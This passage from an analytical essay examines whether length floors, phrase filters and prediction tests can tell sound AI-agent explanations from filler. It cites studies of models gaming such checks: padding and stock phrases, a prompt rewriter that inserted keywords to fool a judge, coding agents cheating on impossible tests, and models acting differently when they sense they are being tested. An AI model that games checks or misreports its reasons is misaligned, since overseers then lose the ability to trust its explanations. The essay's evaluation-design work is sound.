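| Qwen 3 0.6B | 11% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 36% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 7.8% |

Every model's explanations helped predictors on average, which is more encouraging than the planted-reason experiment might suggest. The two studies are compatible, because nobody had given these models a reason that they might leave out of their explanations. Longer text wasn't more informative. The Qwen 3 models' explanations for users averaged 135 words and helped predictors more than their private reasoning, which averaged 722 words. Mayne and colleagues suggest that asking for an explanation makes a model name the features that mattered, while a long trace may make them hard to find.

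An explanation counts as highly misleading whenever all five predictors were wrong after reading it, even if they would have been wrong without it, so the rate doesn't show how often explanations caused the errors. Some models also answer the same question differently on different attempts, which no explanation could help anyone predict. Still, a rate of 6% to 8% for leading models of early 2026 is high for anyone who plans to rely on individual explanations.

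The gain may also overstate how much a model reveals about itself. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, the gain fell only from 36% to 32% for the GPT-5 models and from 35% to 33% for the Gemma 3 models. Most of the benefit came from reading any sensible argument for the answer. The remainder is small but appeared in all five model families, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models know something about their own workings.

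Part of the benefit also came from correcting the predictors' tendency, without an explanation, to predict too often that the answer would change between the two cases. Better predictors made this mistake less and gained less from explanations, about 5 percentage points of accuracy compared with 11 or 12 for the weaker ones. A developer who used a weak predictor would therefore make the explanations look better than they would with a strong one.

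The gain also varied widely by subject. It averaged 43% on diabetes cases but only 6% on moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on the dilemmas was −30%. An average over many subjects can hide failures in the subject where a developer most needs accurate explanations.

This test is harder for a false explanation to pass than the others, because the stated reason has to match how the model behaves when the facts change. The easiest way for a model to pass may be to act on the reason it gives. The test can still miss an influence that never varies among the cases tested. For instance, if an agent favours one supplier and that supplier appears in every case, an explanation about price could predict the agent's choices well.

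Running the test on a working agent would also take more effort than checking a word count. For the deleted folder, a developer could copy the system, change the date someone last opened the files, and see whether the agent still deletes them. The published results cover only yes-or-no questions and choices between two outcomes, and Mayne and colleagues describe extending the measure to free text as an open problem. They also warn that an average may not give enough assurance where a single failure would be serious.

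The paper reports no test on a model with a motive to mislead, which its authors list as an important unanswered question. They occasionally saw signs that a model had recognised that it was being tested, and a model that could do so reliably might follow its stated reasons only while being checked. They also suggest using the gain as a training reward, which would make a high gain weaker evidence of faithfulness.

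## What the cases predict for length floors and phrase filters

A check on explanations is informative only if sound explanations pass it more often than unsound ones. In essay scoring, the gap between good and bad essays' scores narrowed when writers learned what the program counted. The same could happen to an explanation validator, and simple arithmetic shows how much less informative it would become.

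### How a check loses its value

Suppose 80 of an agent's 100 explanations are sound. A new validator passes 90% of the sound ones, which is 72, and 30% of the unsound ones, which is 6. Of the 78 that pass, 72 are sound, so a pass raises the chance that an explanation is sound from 80% to 92%. In general:

odds of soundness after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of sound explanations / pass rate of unsound ones)

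The odds that an explanation is sound start at 4 to 1. Sound explanations pass three times as often as unsound ones (90% versus 30%), so a pass raises the odds to 12 to 1. The table shows what happens if unsound explanations start to pass more often while sound ones stay at 90%.

| Unsound explanations that pass | All explanations that pass | Sound among those that pass | Sound among those rejected |
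|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 78% | 92% | 36% |
| 90% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| 99% | 92% | 78% | 98% |

In the second row, a pass is no evidence either way about whether an explanation is sound. In the third, a pass is slight evidence against an explanation, and nearly all the explanations the validator rejects are sound. Yet the overall pass rate has risen from 78% to 92%, so a developer who watched only that rate would think the agent had improved.

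The third row is plausible, since the specimen validator from the first section accepts the filler about deleting a folder and rejects the useful seven-word code comment.

These pass rates are invented, but a developer can measure the real ones by having people grade a random sample of explanations, including those the validator rejects. If 40 of 200 turn out to be unsound, the standard error on their pass rate is about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 30% from 90%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly recommends tracking how well any score matches an independent measure of quality. It also warns that a score can still match quality on old cases after it has stopped doing so on new ones, so the sample has to be recent.

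### Rewriting after a rejection

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes three ways a system can come to satisfy a score without doing the task: someone updates the model's weights, selects among its outputs, or revises lasting text such as a prompt. The earlier training results, including the one-word history chapter, are examples of the first. An agent that never trains against a validator can still adapt to it by rewriting a rejected explanation or following a prompt that someone has revised so that explanations pass the check.

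Rewriting after a rejection is standard practice, and *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) lists it among thirteen ways to combine language models with rules. The documentation of PraisonAI, an agent framework, has an example that requires an article of at least 100 words, reports the actual word count, and allows up to three retries. Its placeholder article is the sentence "AI is transforming industries..." repeated 20 times. Python would count that as 61 words, because the copies have no space between them, so the check would reject it but would accept 33 copies.

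Even retries without any message weaken a check. If an unsound explanation has a 30% chance of passing on each independent attempt, its chance of passing at least once in four attempts is

1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%

By then, almost all sound explanations would pass, so a pass would raise the chance that an explanation is sound from 80% to only 84%, compared with 92% when the agent gets one attempt. This assumes that rewriting doesn't turn filler into a real reason.

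A message speeds things up. *Less Is More* (2026), which describes building a small language model into a mobile app, reports that the model followed length rules much better when the retry included the reason for the rejection, though it gives no figures. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, measured the effect for 19 models. They set 480 tasks of each of three kinds:

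- write an exact number of words and keep certain terms;
- use required words, sometimes in fixed positions;
- write a set number of sentences while avoiding certain words or keeping each sentence within a length range.

After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol eventually met all the rules in 99.8% of tasks and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%. The average for all the models was 55.5%, and the smallest model's rate was 17.4%. When models failed, they often repeated an earlier draft word for word.

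The specimen validator is easier to satisfy than most of these tasks, since a minimum of 40 words leaves far more room than an exact count. A leading model that sees the rejection message should therefore pass almost every time, whether or not it has a good reason. With a weak model, a pass would partly reflect how well the model follows word counts. Jiang and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the text, so their results show that models can comply but not whether complying makes the text worse.

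Other studies did measure quality after repeated feedback. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rewrite college application essays five times, using scores and comments from a second copy of the same model. The judge's scores rose well above the human graders' scores, which fell on the last rewrite. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and both models are now old. A third copy, given each essay without the earlier conversation, produced scores close to the human ones. This is a reason not to show a judge the drafts it has already rejected.

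More recent evidence comes from *PANINI-DR* (2026), a research agent that answers questions by searching documents. One component proposes findings and another rejects those that fail its checks. The developers varied how many times the first component could retry, using the same 150 questions for each limit.

| Limit on further attempts | Accepted findings that still carried a warning | Correct answers |
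|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 of 773 | 67.3% |
| 2 | 27 of 636 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 2 of 666 | 73.3% |
| 10 | 0 of 673 | 66.0% |

With a limit of 10, every finding passed and the answers were no better than with a limit of 1. The drop from 73.3% to 66.0% is only 11 questions, so it may be partly chance, but the warnings no longer tracked accuracy. This verifier examines evidence, so a check that only counts words would presumably do worse.

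Rewriting can also improve a text. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026) had a second model rewrite an agent's reply once, using the user's request and the record of the agent's work. The share of replies that failed the study's usability test fell from 52% to 36%, and human annotators confirmed the improvement. The second model could add facts from the record, whereas the message "explanation must be at least 40 words" gives a model no facts to add.

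In *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026) tested more informative messages. Their agents answered questions by querying a scientific database, and a program checked each query against a formal description of what the database contains. When the program flagged an answer, the agent tried once more. A message naming the broken rule and the faulty part of the query fixed 28.3% of the flagged wrong answers and spoiled 1.0% of the flagged right ones. The message "Please re-check your answer" fixed 20.2% and spoiled 0.2%. The difference in overall accuracy between the two messages was too small to detect.

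A check can therefore help by making the agent look again, even if passing it is no evidence that the explanation is sound. If the validator rejects 14 unsound explanations out of 100 and the retry makes 28% of them sound, that adds about four sound explanations. But the 28% comes from retries that followed a check on the query itself, and nobody has shown that retries after a complaint about length do as well.

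### Stock wording in a developer's prompt

A developer whose agent keeps failing a phrase filter can easily fix this by putting the phrase in the agent's instructions. Every later explanation will then contain the phrase, and the developer may see the change as ordinary debugging.

The clearest evidence comes from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on programs that automatically rewrite an agent's prompt to raise its score. The agents reviewed contracts and gave a rationale for each finding, and a language model judged whether the rationale matched a human reviewer's. The judge gave too much weight to certain keywords, and the rewriting program exploited this by adding an instruction to begin every rationale with a fixed preamble full of them. The pass rate for rationales rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision at finding defects didn't change.

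This is one incident, and most of Wahi's test sets had fewer than 20 cases. But the figures are close to the arithmetic above. The pass rate rose a lot, while the quality it was supposed to track did not rise. A phrase filter would be even easier to satisfy than that judge, because it checks only for the phrase.

Giving an agent the checker's rules can also weaken the check even when the agent isn't trying to game it. Orzechowski and colleagues put the database description used by the checker into some agents' prompts and gave others a different description. The checker's catch rate on wrong answers was 14 points lower for agents that had seen its description. Those agents may have avoided the errors that the rules cover, leaving errors the checker couldn't detect. Withholding the rules can cause problems too. Two of the rejections that Wahi recorded happened because one component's instructions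 allowed more than the checker did.

Some developers put examples of good explanations in the prompt instead. *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context* (Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues, 2025) tested this on explanations of errors in mathematics, which experts rated from 0 to 2. Models that saw wrong answers, right answers and example explanations averaged 1.01, and models that saw only the answers averaged 0.98. The examples barely improved quality, at least for the models of that time.

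### Six predictions

The predictions below apply to a capable agent that sees the specimen validator's rejection messages and can try again. To test them, a developer could collect explanations of the same actions with and without the validator, and have people grade both sets against the logs.

**Padding.** Explanations that would have been shorter than 40 words will very likely end up just above 40, and the added words will contain few new facts. The precedents are the repeated paragraphs in the e-rater challenge and the padded flower-shop answer. Padding may affect only a minority of explanations, because models already write at length. In *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026), the models' answers to a short question averaged 204 to 306 characters, or roughly 35 to 50 words, compared with 92 characters for students. Explanations probably won't keep growing once they pass the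 minimum.

Nearly every explanation will contain the stock phrase "this action is necessary because", whether or not a reason follows. Wahi's preamble and the templates in the Pearson test make this close to certain. It is less clear that the phrase does any harm, because a good reason can follow it too. But there is little sign that such phrases produce thought. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) removed the ten most common phrases like "let me check" from worked solutions used to teach a model to reason, and the results were about as good.

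**Paraphrase.** The agent will replace "as requested" with something like "in line with the user's instructions" and keep the rest. This is very likely if the rejection message names the phrase. Pearson's candidates moved to new templates once the old ones stopped working, and Wahi admits that a scan for known phrasings misses any wording its author didn't expect. Banned phrases also have honest uses. *Prompt discipline is engineering infrastructure* (2026), a developer's argument for such a list, still permits "for now" when a named person will take the next step on a set date. If the user did ask for the folder to be removed, "as requested" may be the most accurate explanation.

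The share of explanations that pass after retries will approach 100%, and the gap in pass rates between sound and unsound explanations will shrink, so passing will be weaker evidence that an explanation is sound. The first prediction is nearly certain for leading models, given the results from Jiang's team. The second is likely, but it would be disproved if unsound explanations in the developer's graded sample still failed much more often than sound ones after retries.

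Each new list of banned phrases will catch many explanations at first and fewer later, as happened with Pearson's detection rate. This prediction is only moderately certain, because an agent without memory starts each task afresh. Its first drafts may keep failing at the same rate until somebody edits the prompt or trains the agent on accepted explanations, while its final drafts pass from the first day. Frequent updates may still be worthwhile. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that a model's answers kept improving for much longer when penalties were updated during training than when the reward was fixed.

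Length floors and phrase filters are certain to reject some short, honest explanations, but nobody knows how many. An agent that retries will probably write a longer explanation, with the reason buried in filler. Wahi describes a similar error by a language-model judge, which failed an agent for omitting a standard phrase even though it had flagged the right clause for a valid reason.

### Where the analogy is weak

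Unlike most essay scorers, which give a grade, most validators only pass or fail a text, so they should encourage less padding than e-rater did. But a rejected explanation has to be revised until it passes, whereas a weak essay just received a low grade.

Language models also write fluently, which makes the defences against BABEL less useful, because an agent's filler has no strange vocabulary or unrelated words to detect. *AI-generated Essays* (2024) attributes e-rater's high scores for AI-written essays to nearly perfect language with shallow meaning. A detector of unpredictable text might even flag an honest explanation and pass filler, because a specific fact about an old proxy server is harder to predict than a sentence about careful consideration.

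Exam candidates want a visa or a university place, but an agent may have nothing to gain from gaming a validator. This difference favours validators more than any other. An agent that has a real reason can usually just give it, and it gains nothing from a convincing lie if nobody trains it on the validator's verdicts.

The agent's task still can't continue until the explanation passes, and that may be enough to make it invent a reason when it has no good one. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave coding agents tests that contradicted their instructions, so they could pass only by cheating. Letting the agents see failures and resubmit raised the average rate of cheating from 33% to 38%. When the agents could instead stop and flag the task for a person, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. These models are from 2025, but a similar option would be easy to add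 to a validator. It could accept "no specific reason" and send the action to a person, so that the agent never has to invent one.

*SpecBench* (2026) includes results from agents that repeatedly revised code to improve a measured score. The share of cases in which the score improved without any gain on the real task rose from 26.4% after 10 rounds of revision to 57.8% after 100. Explanations rarely go through that many rounds, so the pressure on them should be lower.

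Actions also leave records that a developer can check, which opinion essays don't. One agent may write thousands of explanations, so the developer can look for the same sentence attached to unrelated actions. Pearson had to collect answers from many candidates to look for this kind of repetition.

### The case for keeping surface checks

The best argument for a length floor is that some output is empty or broken, and a few lines of code can catch it. In an early version of Wahi's system, the program that improved prompts replaced a judge's scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained any scores, so the software filled in a default of 3 out of 5 each time. This happened to lower the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system adopted the broken prompt. A simple test for missing fields would have prevented this.

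Wahi now runs string and count checks first, a language-model judge second, and a full test of the system last. The first step takes almost no compute, the second takes on the order of ten thousand tokens, and the third on the order of ten million. The string and count checks can reject a change that the judge would have approved, but passing them is never enough for a change to be approved.

The database study shows what to expect from such a screen. Retrying whenever a query returned nothing caught only 2.5% of the agents' real wrong answers, but it wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the right ones. Checking against the curated database description caught 18.9% of the wrong answers and flagged 16.8% of the right ones, little better than flagging at random. The empty-result check caught 79% of artificial errors, because most of those returned nothing. A developer who tests a validator on blank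 or one-word explanations will likewise overestimate how many real bad explanations it catches.

A reasonable screen would reject an explanation that is empty, cut off, still a placeholder or in the wrong format. A floor of three or four words would be enough for this, and the seven-word comment would pass. Phrase lists can still be used to flag texts for a reader, as ETS does with its advisories. Knowledge Space's *Agent Scope Evasion*, a secondary source, reports that a phrase guard on one coding agent fired 173 times in 17 days, on wording such as "not caused by my changes". Those matches are useful places to look, although some of the statements may have been true.

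In a course on its coding tool, Anthropic advises that when the software blocks an action, the message should include the reason and how to get approval. When a check rejects an explanation, the most useful message would specify which fact is missing, such as when somebody last opened the files. An agent can look that up, and the developer can check the answer.

### Comparing the designs

Some designs in the table have faced much harder tests than others. People adapted to Pearson's phrase list in a live exam, and Huang's team trained models against a check on cited evidence. Researchers have tested most of the other designs only against tricks they chose in advance, so the better results for those designs may partly reflect easier tests.

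| Design | What it stopped | What it missed | How hard it was tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier flags | BABEL essays and many off-topic answers | Fluent filler and ordinary templates | Lightly: the BABEL test used one known generator, and no writer adapted |
| Updated phrase lists | 58% of heavily templated essays in the test by Samant and colleagues, with no false alarms | New and private templates | Hard in live use, but the published accuracy test had only 106 essays |
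| Human readers | Repeated paragraphs and most obvious nonsense | Templates they hadn't seen before | Hard: a deliberate challenge and many years of real exams |
| Comparison across many texts | Templates that no single answer gives away | Text that only one person uses | In live exams, but with no published catch rate |
| Scoring of specified content | Duplicated answers and restated questions | A stock promise to be respectful, and some answers to the wrong question | Moderately: many alterations, none adapted to the scorer |
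| Checks against records | Reasons that contradict the facts or cite unreliable evidence | True statements that weren't the real reason | Moderately: three small models trained on a reward that also counted correct choices |
| Prediction tests | Explanations that don't fit what the model does in a similar case | Influences that never vary between cases | Lightly: 18 models, none trained to pass or known to have a motive to mislead |
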